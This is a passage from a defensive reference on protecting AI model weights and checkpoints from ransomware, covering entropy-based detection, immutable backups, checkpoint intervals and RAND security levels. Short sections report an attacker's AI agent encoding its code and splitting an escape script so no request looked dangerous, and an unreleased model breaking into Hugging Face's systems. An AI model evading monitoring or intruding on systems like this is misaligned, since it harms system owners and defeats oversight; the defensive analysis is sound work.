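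The alarm on a decoy file should respond to writing, renaming and deletion, but not reading, because backup programs and hash checkers read every file. Decoys shouldn't go inside a model's folder or a dataset. A strict verifier would reject the model for having an extra file, and a training program that loads every file in a folder might try to train on the decoy.

### Measuring randomness

Encrypted data looks random, and *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (2021) found that virtually all proposed behavioural detectors use this as a key feature. They measure it as entropy. If p is the share of a file's bytes that have a particular value, the entropy in bits per byte is:

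**H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the 256 possible values**

A file that repeats one byte has a Shannon entropy of 0 bits per byte, and a file in which all 256 byte values are equally common has an entropy of 8. Encrypted files come very close to 8.

Ordinary 16-bit weights score lower because their exponent bits are partly predictable. A bfloat16 weight has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Most weights in a model are of similar size, so their exponents take only a few values. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) measured about 2.6 bits of information in the eight exponent bits and found the other eight bits almost random. Each 16-bit weight therefore holds about 10.6 bits of information, so a suitable compressor can shrink the file by about a third without loss. *LCT* (2026) gives nearly the same figure, 10.46 bits, for numbers drawn from a normal distribution, which suggests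 that the result isn't limited to a few models.

Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *ZipNN*, reached that saving by compressing the exponents separately. An ordinary entropy detector counts all bytes together, so the general-purpose compressor Zstd is a better guide to what it would measure. The first two rows below use their results for Zstd. Multiplying the compressed size by eight gives the approximate entropy:

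| Data | Size after compression | Approximate bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 16-bit weights | 77.7% | 6.2 |
| OLMo 1B, 32-bit weights | 92.3% | 7.4 |
| Models quantized with GPTQ or AWQ | 85–91% | 6.8–7.3 |
| Quantized models in GGUF format | No reduction | Close to 8 |
| Encrypted data | No reduction | Close to 8 |

Fully encrypting a 16-bit model therefore raises its entropy from about 6.2 to 8, which is easy to detect. Encrypting one of these GGUF models barely changes its entropy, which is already near 8, so a detector set to flag anything near 8 would also flag the unencrypted file.

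Quantized weights look random because the conversion removes most of the repetition in the exponents. Weights in a small block share one scale, and the short codes that remain are spread fairly evenly. But how random they look depends on the method. In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found only 0.6 to 1.0 bits of information in each weight of a simple four-bit format, because most weights had rounded to the same few values. AWQ files were much closer to random, at 1.1 to 1.3 times their theoretical minimum size.

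### Why partial encryption is harder to see

A locker that encrypts only part of a file barely changes the file's average entropy. The four regions VECT encrypts would raise the entropy of the 16 GB model in the earlier example by less than 0.0001 bits per byte. A detector that examined the file in 10 KB pieces could still find them, since each region is 32 KB long and would stand out from the weights around it.

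That method also fails on smaller regions. Kim and colleagues report that Black Basta, another ransomware family, encrypts the first 5,000 bytes of files over 1 GB, then 64 bytes out of every 6,400. A 64-byte sample can contain at most 64 different values, so its measured entropy can't exceed 6 bits per byte, however random it is. In samples this small, chance variation hides the difference between encrypted and normal data.

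Kim and colleagues instead check whether a file still follows the rules of its format. In a safetensors file, this would catch damage to the header but not changes to the weight values after it, because the format accepts any numbers there.

A check designed for weights could go further by looking at their exponents. Only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents appear in the models that Hershcovitch and colleagues examined. Encryption makes all 256 equally likely, so in an encrypted 64-byte region, which holds 32 weights, about 27 would have an exponent not found in those models. This check is based on a calculation and has not been tested. It would not work on quantized codes, where every value is allowed. For finished weights, a hash is simpler and detects any change. The exponent check would be more useful for new checkpoints that have no manifest yet.

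### What the tests found

*Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (Ineza, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) tested partial encryption on 26,482 files of 11 types, including office documents, images and video. A neural network trained on untouched and fully encrypted files told the two apart perfectly. When only 10% of each file was encrypted, its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Training on partly encrypted files raised average accuracy across all levels of encryption from 61% to 84%.

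Examining files in 10 KB pieces worked much better. With 10% of the file encrypted, accuracy ranged from 73.5% for Word documents to 100% for MP4 video. MP4 files, like GGUF files, look nearly random before an attack, so the video result suggests that a network trained on GGUF files might detect encryption that a simple entropy threshold misses.

Kim and colleagues ran 78 real ransomware samples against 140 text files. Their format checks identified every encrypted file and raised no false alarms. Text is an easy case, because random bytes rarely form valid text. Neither team's test files included AI models, so we don't know how well these detectors would protect weights.

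*A Hybrid Framework For Crypto-Ransomware Detection In Enterprise Shared Storage* (2026) covers a setup closer to the way a cluster stores its checkpoints. It reports 99.6% accuracy, no missed attacks and a false-alarm rate of 0.004%. These figures are inconsistent, since error rates that low would put accuracy above 99.99%. The false-alarm rate may be 0.4%, which is 0.004 as a fraction.

A training job with 64 processes that saves every hour writes 1,536 files a day. If a detector judged each file once, a false-positive rate of 0.004% would mean a false alarm about every 16 days, and 0.4% would mean about six a day. The paper's harmless and malicious samples also came from the same test system, and a real cluster would probably produce more unexpected cases.

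### How much time a defender has

To encrypt 1 TB completely, a locker has to read 1 TB and write 1 TB. The table assumes that reading and writing share the stated speed and that the processor keeps up. Hershcovitch and colleagues measured 8 GB/s per worker on a high-performance cluster file system. The 1 GB/s figure represents a slower disk. The terabyte is split into 220 files of about 4.6 GB each.

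| What the locker encrypts | Data read and written | Time at 1 GB/s | Time at 8 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2 TB | 33 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 64 bytes in every 6,400 | About 1.3 TB | 22 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10%, in large blocks | 200 GB | 3 minutes | 25 seconds |
| VECT's four regions per file | 58 MB | Under a second | Under a second |

The pattern in the second row is slow because disks commonly work in 4 KB blocks. Changing 64 bytes means rewriting a whole block, and this pattern touches about two-thirds of the blocks.

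Published speed tests are a poor guide to these times because they use many small files. In 2022, Splunk's *Ransomware Encrypts Nearly 100,000 Files in Under 45 Minutes* reported a median of just under 43 minutes for about 54 GB. Splunk's *Gone in 52 Seconds…and 42 Minutes* lists the fastest sample, from LockBit, at four minutes and nine seconds. In newer tests, Index Engines measured a median of about 97,000 files an hour, or 10,000 in roughly six minutes, which the company says is faster than most response teams can escalate an alert.

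Suppose an engineer on call needs 15 minutes to read an alert, decide that it is real and disconnect the machine. By then, a locker encrypting everything would have processed 450 GB on the slower disk. On the faster system, it would have finished the whole terabyte more than ten minutes before the engineer disconnected the machine. An automatic response within ten seconds would limit the loss to about 5 GB on the slower disk or 40 GB on the faster system. Even that would be too late against VECT, so an earlier sign, such as the Docker request, has to trigger the response.

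### Automatic isolation and false alarms

The cost of a false alarm depends mostly on the size of the cluster. At $2.82 an hour for each H100, stopping 16,000 of them for half an hour wastes about $22,600, and the developer may also have to repeat any work done since the last checkpoint. Stopping the insurance company's eight H100s for the same time wastes about $11. A small developer can therefore let software disconnect a machine on fairly weak evidence, but a large one needs stronger evidence because six false alarms a day would idle its cluster for three hours.

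A large developer can limit the disruption by choosing a milder response. Making the storage read-only for ten minutes protects the existing checkpoints from every machine, and the training job can usually continue computing in the meantime. The developer's engineers should test this beforehand, because some training programs crash when they can't save. Even if the program keeps running, a hardware failure during those ten minutes would set training back further than usual.

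Changes to finished weights or decoys justify an automatic response, as do unexpected privileged containers. High entropy in a new file should only prompt a closer look.

If software stops a suspicious process, pausing it is better than ending it or switching off the machine, because the encryption key may still be in memory.

### Agents that explain themselves

Attackers' AI agents have written comments about what they are doing, which gives defenders an unusual advantage. In Clark's words, "Intent is now legible". An investigator who reads a comment about which database to destroy can tell within seconds that an odd command is part of an attack, and which system is in danger next. Security software could also search incoming commands for such phrases, but it would have to decode them first, because JADEPUFFER's agent sent its code encoded. In July the agent also sent its first escape script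 one line at a time, so that no single request looked dangerous.

The comments can be wrong, and SC Media repeated Sysdig's warning not to take them at face value. A responder who believed the first campaign's unsupported claim that a backup existed might have assumed that paying the ransom would recover the data.

This advantage may not last long, because an operator can tell the model to leave out comments or run a simple program that removes them. The JADEPUFFER operator had done neither by the second campaign, even though Sysdig had already publicised the habit. Comments in the final escape script still labelled its steps, including the trial scan and the live run. Careless operators may go on leaving comments for years, but defenders can't assume the next one will be careless. An agent that writes no comments would still have to contact Docker and overwrite the weights, so alerts on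 those actions would keep working.

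## Backups that an intruder cannot erase

If ransomware finishes encrypting the model before anyone can stop it, the developer needs a copy that the intruder could not change. Training checkpoints rarely qualify, because they are usually stored where the training job can write, so an intruder who controls the job can change them too.

### Whether a backup can restore a model

Finished model weights are easier to restore from backup than most business data because they never change. A six-month-old copy of a model that is still in service has the same bytes as the original and works exactly as it did, whereas a customer database backup of that age is missing six months of new customers. Nothing about the files themselves supports Clark's claim that companies can restore encrypted business files from backups but often can't do the same with production models.

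The claim makes more sense for a model that a team is still improving. Clark points out that a company restoring from a backup loses the work done since it was made, which can include weeks or months of training and data preparation. But a gap of months means that the team backed up its files too rarely. Clark also recommends offline or immutable copies of production models, which would be odd advice if such copies could not restore them.

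He may simply mean that many companies have no backup of their models. This is plausible, because the files are large and teams may assume they could retrain, but he gives no figures.

### Why training checkpoints are not backups

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup, describes the training of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on a cluster of 504 GPUs. Lablup counted 523 checkpoints in 55 days, averaging about 1.3 TB each. They all went to one shared file system, whose contents grew by about 510 TB, mostly from checkpoints.

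These copies protected the run against broken hardware. They would have been much less useful against an intruder, because the training machines needed write access to the file system that held them. Someone with an account that could delete the newest checkpoint could probably have deleted the hundreds of older ones too.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Engineers choose the time between checkpoints by weighing the time spent saving against the work they would have to repeat after a failure. The standard rule comes from Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, published in 1974.

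Let S be the time that one save takes, M the average time between failures and T the time between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share S/T of the running time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so failures waste a further share T/(2M). The total is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives:

**T = √(2 × S × M)**

Young's example was an IBM computer that took 15 seconds to save and failed about every 15 hours. The formula gave an interval of 21 minutes. Engineers still use the formula. *Leto* (2026) applies it to language-model training, and *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same rule for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model that saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes.

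*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training, or about one every 186 minutes. If each save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes.

The result depends heavily on what counts as time spent saving a checkpoint. Large systems pause training only briefly and finish writing the checkpoint in the background. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) explains that only the pause, which typically lasts seconds, belongs in the formula. A ten-second pause would reduce the Llama 3 interval to about eight minutes, close to the nine minutes that MLCommons estimates for a cluster of that size.

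With an 18-second save and a failure about every 56 hours, the formula gives a best interval of 45 minutes, but the Solar Open team saved every 133 minutes for most of the run. Lablup estimated that saving and repeated work took up 2.2% of the training time. With saves every 45 minutes, the same calculation gives about 1.3%.

The rule works less well on the largest clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a Meta cluster of that size has a failure every 18 minutes and needs up to ten minutes to restart. *SPARe* (2026) notes that Young's formula suits runs that lose more time to repeated work than to restarts. Meta's newer system restarts only the affected part of the cluster, which copies its state from the memory of working machines. It normally writes a full checkpoint to remote storage only every 100 steps,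 or about every 33 minutes. If an intruder shut down the whole cluster, only the remote copy would be left.

Young's formula also assumes that the latest checkpoint survives the failure. This is reasonable when a processor breaks, but an intruder may delete every checkpoint, and saving more often to the same place doesn't prevent that.

### Copies under a separate account

Protection against an intruder requires a second set of copies that the training system cannot change. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends using three accounts. The production account runs the company's systems, a recovery account only holds the backups, and a third account provides an isolated place to test restored files before anyone relies on them. Recovery shouldn't depend on production's logins, encryption keys or network, because the intruder may control them.

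For a model developer, the safest arrangement is for a program in the recovery account to fetch each checkpoint, instead of having the training machine send it. That way, an intruder who searches the training machine won't find a password for the backups. The program needs permission to read finished checkpoints and to add files to the backup store, but it doesn't need permission to delete anything in either place.

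AWS also sells a ready-made version, described in its *Logically air-gapped vault*. The vault has a permanent lock and keeps every copy for at least seven days. Its owner can share it with a clean account and restore from there. AWS stores the copies in accounts that it owns, and the separation comes from accounts and permissions. It is not a true air gap, which would mean that no network connects the two systems.

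A backup of virtual disks in the vault has to be smaller than 16 TB. A 980 GB checkpoint fits easily, but a 63 TB dataset like the one used to train Apertus would need another kind of storage, such as S3.

A single stolen administrator login can also endanger recovery. AWS (2025) added an option that requires a team of named people to approve access to the vault from a new account. The team should include people who can be reached at night, or the approval could delay a recovery by hours.

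### Retention locks

A retention lock is the usual way to make a copy immutable. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes several settings for S3, and they differ mainly in who can end the protection early:

| Setting | How long it protects a file | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance mode | Until a set date | Nobody, unless someone closes the whole AWS account |
| Governance mode | Until a set date | Anyone with a special bypass permission |
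| Legal hold | Until someone removes it | Anyone with permission to change legal holds |
| Event hold | While the hold is on, and for a set period afterwards | Releasing the hold only starts the set period |

Only compliance mode meets this reference's definition of an immutable copy, and even that copy is lost if the account is deleted. Governance mode is useful for trying out a retention period before making it permanent, but it is weak against a stolen administrator account. Amazon's web console requests the bypass automatically, so an intruder whose stolen login has the bypass permission can delete a file there as if it had no lock.

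AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (2026) announced the newest setting, the event hold, in September. It suits models in service because nobody knows in advance when a company will retire one. The company could place an event hold on the weights with a 90-day period and release it when it replaces the model. If an intruder released the hold, the company would still have 90 days to notice. Shortening the period does not bring forward an end date that S3 has already set.

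A locked file in S3 can appear deleted or encrypted when the original is still there. The lock protects one version of the file. S3 reports an ordinary delete request as successful but only adds a marker that hides that version. Ransomware can also save an encrypted file under the same name, which becomes the current version. A company whose bucket looks empty or full of encrypted files should check for earlier versions before negotiating.

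Developers with their own hardware can use similar locks. VAST Data, which made the storage for the Solar Open cluster, offers retention periods and legal holds for buckets. But a lock in storage software gives little protection against someone who controls the machines it runs on and can erase the disks. A company running its own storage also needs a copy somewhere else.

### Delayed deletion and offline copies

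Delayed deletion is a simpler safeguard, in which the storage service keeps a deleted file for a while so it can be recovered. According to Google Cloud's *Soft delete*, Google's version also covers overwritten files, is on by default, and keeps files for seven days. Customers can extend the period to 90 days or switch the feature off, according to the company's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*.

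Nobody can force Google to erase a soft-deleted file during its retention period. However, Google Cloud's *Soft Delete* also says that the service doesn't keep files deleted after the feature is switched off. An intruder who can change the bucket's settings could therefore switch it off and then delete the model. Delayed deletion protects well against mistakes and hurried intruders, but it doesn't replace a lock.

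Customers should also check that soft delete is on. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, announced that it would disable soft delete on the Google buckets it creates because the feature raised customers' costs. The cost can be considerable for training. If a job saved and deleted full checkpoints every hour, as in the earlier example, the service would always be holding about 165 TB of deleted files.

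An offline copy is on a disk or tape that no computer can reach. It is the cheapest strong protection for a small developer, since a full training state of 980 GB fits on one ordinary hard disk. Writing it at 200 MB a second takes about 80 minutes. The disk is vulnerable while it is connected, so the developer should have at least two and never connect them all at once. The main weakness is that someone has to remember to make the copy. Offline copies work better for finished models than for a training run that changes every day.

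### What thirty copies cost

A 980 GB checkpoint takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second link if nothing else is using the link and the storage is fast enough. Storing 30 daily copies takes 29.4 TB.

If storage costs 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month and the provider doesn't charge for the transfer, the thirty copies cost $676 a month. Storage for rarely read files is cheaper. AWS's *Amazon S3 removes 30-day minimum for transitions to S3 Standard-IA* (2026) puts the saving at up to 40%, which would reduce the bill to as little as about $406.

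Suppose the checkpoints come from a run on 512 H100s at $2.82 an hour each, or about $34,700 a day. An intruder destroys everything on the main storage on day 30:

| Separate copies | Storage cost a month | Most computing lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,040,000 |
| One a week | $90 | $243,000 |
| One a day | $676 | $34,700 |

Young's reasoning can also find the cheapest interval between these copies. The price of a copy replaces the time to save, and the time between attacks replaces the time between failures. Dividing by the price of an hour's work then gives an answer in hours:

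**T = √(2 × price of a copy × hours between attacks ÷ price of an hour's work)**

Each copy costs about $22.50 to keep for a month, and an hour of this run costs $1,444. If a destructive attack happens once in ten years of training, which is only a guess, making a copy about every 52 hours costs the least. Daily copies would cost about $2,400 a year more on average, but they would cut the most computing an attack could destroy from about $75,000 worth to $34,700. Most companies would probably pay that for the smaller worst case. Hourly copies would be hard to justify at these prices unless attacks were far more common.

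### What a usable restoration needs

Each backup of a training run should include more than the weights:

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights | There is no model to run |
| Optimizer state | Training resumes with a jump in error, or has to start again |
| Data snapshot and order | The run may repeat some examples and skip others |
| Code, including library versions | The weights may not load, or may give different answers |
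| Configuration and random seeds | Nobody knows the network's shape or the training settings |
| Tokenizer | The model receives the wrong numbers for each piece of text |
| Evaluation results | Nobody can tell whether the restored model matches the old one |

The items in a backup also have to come from the same training step. In Meta's system, a very small position file records which data each processor will read next. Salpekar and colleagues update this file at every step so that the model trains on each batch exactly once, but they normally save the weights to remote storage only every 100 steps. If a team restored weights from step 90,000 with a position file from step 100,000, the model would miss 10,000 steps' worth of data without any visible failure. A signed manifest that covers every item in the backup would help prevent such a mismatch.

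Passwords and access keys should not be in the backup. AWS recommends issuing new ones after an attack, rebuilding machines from reviewed code, and restoring only data from the backup. Files that a program can derive from other data, such as vector indexes, are restored last.

### Which files to protect first

A useful way to rank files is to ask what it would cost to replace each one if everything else survived. For the insurance company described earlier, which fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model, the answer would be roughly this:

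| Item | Assumed size | Cost of replacing only this item |
|---|---|---|
| Code, settings and experiment logs | Under 1 GB | Up to $120,000 of engineers' time |
| Labels for 20,000 claims | Under 1 GB | $66,700 |
| Fine-tuned weights | 16 GB | Up to $22,700 of computing, plus new tests |
| Optimizer state and 32-bit master weights | 96 GB | Nothing, unless the company wants to continue the run |
| Public base model | 16 GB | Nothing, while its publisher keeps it online |

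The labels and logs are the most expensive files to replace, but they are also the smallest and might be on an engineer's laptop, so a backup plan that concentrated on the large weight files could miss them. The company should still restore the weights first, because customers need the model immediately.

Storing everything in the table would cost the company about $3 a month, so it has no reason to leave anything out. The ranking matters more to a developer with hundreds of terabytes. Copying a 63 TB dataset over the same 10-gigabit link would take about 14 hours, and storing the copy would cost about $1,450 a month. One locked copy is enough if the dataset doesn't change. If the text came from a public collection that is still available, the developer could save only the code that prepared it and accept a slower recovery.

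### The Kyoto University loss

In December 2021, a backup program deleted about 77 TB of files from Kyoto University's supercomputer over about 43 hours. The university's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) reports the loss of about 34 million files belonging to 14 research groups. The university could not restore the files of four of the groups from a backup.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the system, accepted full responsibility. According to HPE's explanation, quoted in The Stack, the backup script included a command to delete log files more than ten days old. HPE had improved the script and renamed a variable used by that command, then installed the new version while the old one was still running. The computer switched to the new version partway through, when the variable had no value, and the command deleted researchers' files instead of old logs.

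The files it deleted had not changed since 3 December, so work from the previous few days survived. A similar fault would be especially damaging to AI developers, because finished weights never change and would soon be old enough to delete.

The Kyoto incident involved no intruder, but a program with permission to delete the original files can do as much harm as ransomware. A backup program should have permission only to read the originals. A separate program with access only to the log folder can delete old logs. An hourly limit on how many files any program may delete might have stopped the Kyoto script on the first evening. Locked copies in a second system would also have let the university recover the files it could not restore.

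### Copies made after the intruder arrived

The newest backup is usually the best choice after a hardware failure, but after a break-in it may contain whatever the intruder changed. AWS advises investigators to find the earliest sign of the intruder in the logs. The team then tests the newest copy from before that date and moves to an older one if the test fails.

A month of daily copies may not go back far enough. Tian Keyu's former colleagues at ByteDance say he sabotaged training from March to the end of July 2024. If they are right, thirty daily copies held on 30 July would all date from the period of sabotage. Seven daily, four weekly and six monthly copies would reach back about half a year. These 17 copies would take up less space than thirty daily ones and cost about $383 a month at the price assumed above. S3 allows a separate retention date for each file, so the monthly copies can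 stay locked for longer.

Each extra day the company goes back in the 512-GPU training run costs another $34,700, so restoring a copy from 20 days earlier would mean repeating almost $700,000 of computing. Investigators can therefore save the company a lot of money by narrowing down the date of the break-in. The date hardly matters for finished weights, because a recent copy is as good as an older one if it matches a manifest that the company signed before the break-in.

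Restoring a whole machine is riskier than restoring only the model, because a full disk image could bring back something like the scheduled task that JADEPUFFER's agent left behind. Checkpoints saved with pickle can also carry code, so the team should first open them in the isolated account.

### Restoration drills

A backup that nobody has restored may turn out to be incomplete or unreadable. AWS also distinguishes between restoring a file, which shows that the copy is readable, and checking that it is safe to use. For a model, a drill could go like this:

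1. Choose a copy at random, and give the written instructions to someone who did not write them.
2. Restore the copy in the isolated account, using no production passwords.
3. Check the signed manifest, load the model and run the recorded evaluations.
4. If it is a training checkpoint, resume training for a few hundred steps.
5. Record how long each step took and what was missing.

The drill needs only part of the cluster. A 980 GB training state fits in the memory of 16 H100s, provided the software can load a checkpoint on fewer processors than were used to save it. Using them for two hours would cost about $90. A small developer could run the drill every few months and after any major change to its training software.

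A small drill is a poor guide to how quickly a large run will restart. The Solar Open team needed 33 minutes on average to load its checkpoint and data, although the storage was in the same cluster. Lablup found a storage bottleneck at about 60 machines that had not appeared in tests with two to four. At one point, programs competing for access to the training data delayed the start by more than eight hours. Large developers should therefore use a planned maintenance stop to time at least one restart of the full cluster from the second set of copies.

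### Where immutable copies fail

A locked backup preserves whatever was copied into it, including damage. If ransomware encrypts a model before the next scheduled backup, the new copy will contain encrypted weights, and nobody can delete it until the lock expires. The older copies will still be good, but they will all expire if the attack goes unnoticed for long enough. This is a particular risk for archived models that nobody uses.

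Locks also need to be renewed before they expire. AWS describes a weekly job that extends the locks on files whose protection is running out. If an intruder stops that job and waits, the files eventually become deletable. The intruder could also stop the program that makes new copies, so that the old ones gradually become less useful. An alert for a missing daily copy would reveal this within a day.

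The account is another weak point, because AWS deletes a closed account's backups after 90 days, even if they are in a locked vault. The company needs to make sure that warnings about the account reach several people, since a single engineer may have left. A second copy with a different provider would survive the loss of the account, but every extra copy is another place from which someone could steal the weights.

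AWS lets customers encrypt a backup vault with their own key. A company that does this has to protect the key as carefully as the files, because if an intruder destroyed the only key, the locked copies would survive but nobody could read them.

Mistakes in compliance mode are hard to undo. Locking 29.4 TB for ten years instead of 30 days would commit the company to about $81,000 of storage at the price assumed above. AWS's locked vaults allow at least three days to correct such an error before the lock becomes permanent, but an intruder can also remove the lock during that time.

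If training data includes personal records, a company may have to erase a customer's data on request, but it can't remove one person's records from a locked file. Locking personal data for shorter periods reduces the problem but leaves less time to discover an attack. The company can keep its weights and code locked for much longer.

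## Security standards for model weights and whether they cover destruction

Each backup of a model is another copy that could be stolen. This matters little to a company running a model whose weights are already public, but a frontier developer may fear theft more than loss. RAND, a US research organisation, wrote the best-known standard for protecting weights. It focuses on theft, and some of its advice conflicts with the advice on backups.

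### RAND's five levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. It then described five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which should stop a more capable attacker than the one before:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
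|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Central storage, approval by several people for sensitive access, interfaces that make copying hard |
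| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, processors that keep weights encrypted in memory |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone with access, no way to retrieve a lost key |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

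Most ransomware criminals belong in the second or third row, and some need even less skill. The regular updates in SL1 would have closed the Langflow flaw that JADEPUFFER's agent used, because the fix had been available for more than a year.

RAND limits its study to "the risk from theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights. It says that protecting a model's integrity and availability is also important but leaves both out. When RAND's experts judged how feasible each attack was, they therefore counted it as successful only if it helped the attacker steal weights. NotPetya, a wiper that caused more than $10 billion of damage, appears only as an example of what attackers can do with a flaw in widely used software. The overview of the security levels mentions backup tools once, in Security Level 1 (SL1), under the measures for assets other than weights.

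Many of the measures still make destruction harder. An intruder has to get in whether they want to copy the weights or encrypt them, so software updates, strong logins and approval by several people help against both. Limits on outgoing data help only against theft.

### Work on the highest level

In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This was an informed guess, since the companies do not publish their levels. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, proposed a national programme to reach the top level. Nevo also warned that AI models would increasingly help attackers with fewer resources, making the lower levels less safe than they look.

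The task force is a non-profit project whose members include security staff from AI companies. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its first draft standard, came out in March 2026 and describes a network with no outside connections. The network holds the weights in "weight enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single building, runs only tested and signed code, and has a physical limit on how much data can leave.

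The draft's objectives include integrity and availability as well as secrecy, but none of its ten groups of controls covers backup and recovery. The draft builds on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which covers them in a separate group called contingency planning. The omission may be temporary, because the draft so far covers only measures that take years to prepare, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to base the full standard on government requirements that include contingency planning.

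Some of the draft's controls would work well against ransomware. An enclave that refuses unsigned code, for example, should prevent a locker such as ENCFORGE from starting. Other controls create new ways to lose data. Chips may erase sensitive data when they detect tampering, so a false alarm could destroy an encryption key.

The limit on outgoing data also slows backups sent over the network. If a developer sets the limit so that stealing 140 GB of weights would take a year, a 980 GB checkpoint would take seven years to transfer. Thiergart and colleagues require larger transfers to be carried by hand on encrypted disks, so a developer could make backups that way. At least two authorised people must be present in the secure area at all times, which would make it harder for one employee to walk out with an extra disk.

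### What the developers say

Anthropic has broadened its stated security aims. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes protections meant to stop outsiders from obtaining model weights. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated on 19 October 2026, defines security as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models.

Some of the roadmap's projects could help against alteration. Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, which would help investigators find out when sabotage began. It has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights, which might catch changes made to weights in memory, like GPUHammer's.

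None of the published goals covers backups or how quickly Anthropic could recover a lost model. Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public version, so it may have such goals internally.

In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into physical security for those environments.

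Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits Anthropic to keeping protections at least as strong as those from 2025. It recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level alone. The policy is about catastrophes, including those someone could cause with "stolen or modified model weights". A destroyed model can't be misused, so a policy of this kind has little reason to cover destruction.

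Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI applies security controls once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, according to the outside analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has separate sections on security and on critical safety incidents. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had changed its practices after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

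That incident shows that a developer's own model can be the intruder. OpenAI says it now monitors every agentic use of its Astra model, including during training and evaluation, and can interrupt risky actions. Such monitoring could stop an agent from deleting checkpoints as well as copying weights.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also refers to RAND's security levels. It describes their purpose as preventing exfiltration, which means moving the weights out of the company's control.

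### Why more copies increase the risk of theft

RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of controlled and monitored systems. One of the 38 attacks it lists is finding an extra copy with weaker protection. But a developer preparing for a ransomware attack wants copies in several places and under separate accounts.

Suppose each copy of a model's weights has a 1% chance a year of being stolen and a 1% chance of being destroyed, and what happens to one copy does not affect the others. If a developer keeps three copies instead of one, the chance of losing them all in a year falls from 1% to one in a million, but the chance that at least one is stolen rises from 1% to almost 3%.

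In practice, copies are rarely this independent. If one administrator's login gives access to all three, an intruder who steals it can probably destroy them all, so the extra copies add to the risk of theft but give little protection against loss.

Some of RAND's experts thought access to the weights had to be cut to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. A very small group is harder to infiltrate but may be slower to approve a restoration at night.

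The right balance depends on the model. The insurance company described earlier would lose about $308,000 if its only copy disappeared, while a thief might gain little from a model that sorts its claims, so the company should make the extra copies. RAND did not write its standards for such companies, since it excludes models whose weights are not critical to protect. A strict reading of its SL2 rule against weights on local devices might forbid a small developer from keeping an offline copy on a hard disk.

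A frontier developer is unlikely to lose every copy of a finished model, because finished models usually run on many machines. Unreleased checkpoints are harder to protect because there are fewer copies and a stolen one could do great harm.

### Backups that only several people can read

Encryption lets a developer keep more copies without giving a thief more readable ones. A backup system could work like this:

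1. On a machine with no network connection, the developer creates a key pair and divides the private key among several people.
2. The backup program applies hybrid encryption to each checkpoint, using the public key, and sends the result to an immutable store.
3. To restore a checkpoint, enough of the key holders meet at an isolated machine to decrypt it.

Ransomware uses the same method, but with the attacker holding the private key instead of the owner. An intruder who takes over the backup program can read the checkpoint it is copying, but not the older backups. The intruder can also use the public key to create a convincing fake backup, so the owner still needs a signed manifest to tell which backups are genuine.

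Losing the private key makes every backup unreadable at once. Wiping hundreds of terabytes would take an intruder hours, but erasing the key, which is only a few kilobytes, could do the same damage.

Official advice conflicts on whether information should remain accessible after a key is lost. RAND's SL5 includes an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any other way to retrieve a key. A control in NIST's catalogue for its most sensitive category of systems requires information to stay available after users lose their keys. The full SL5 standard will have to reconcile the two, since it is meant to build on requirements derived from that catalogue.

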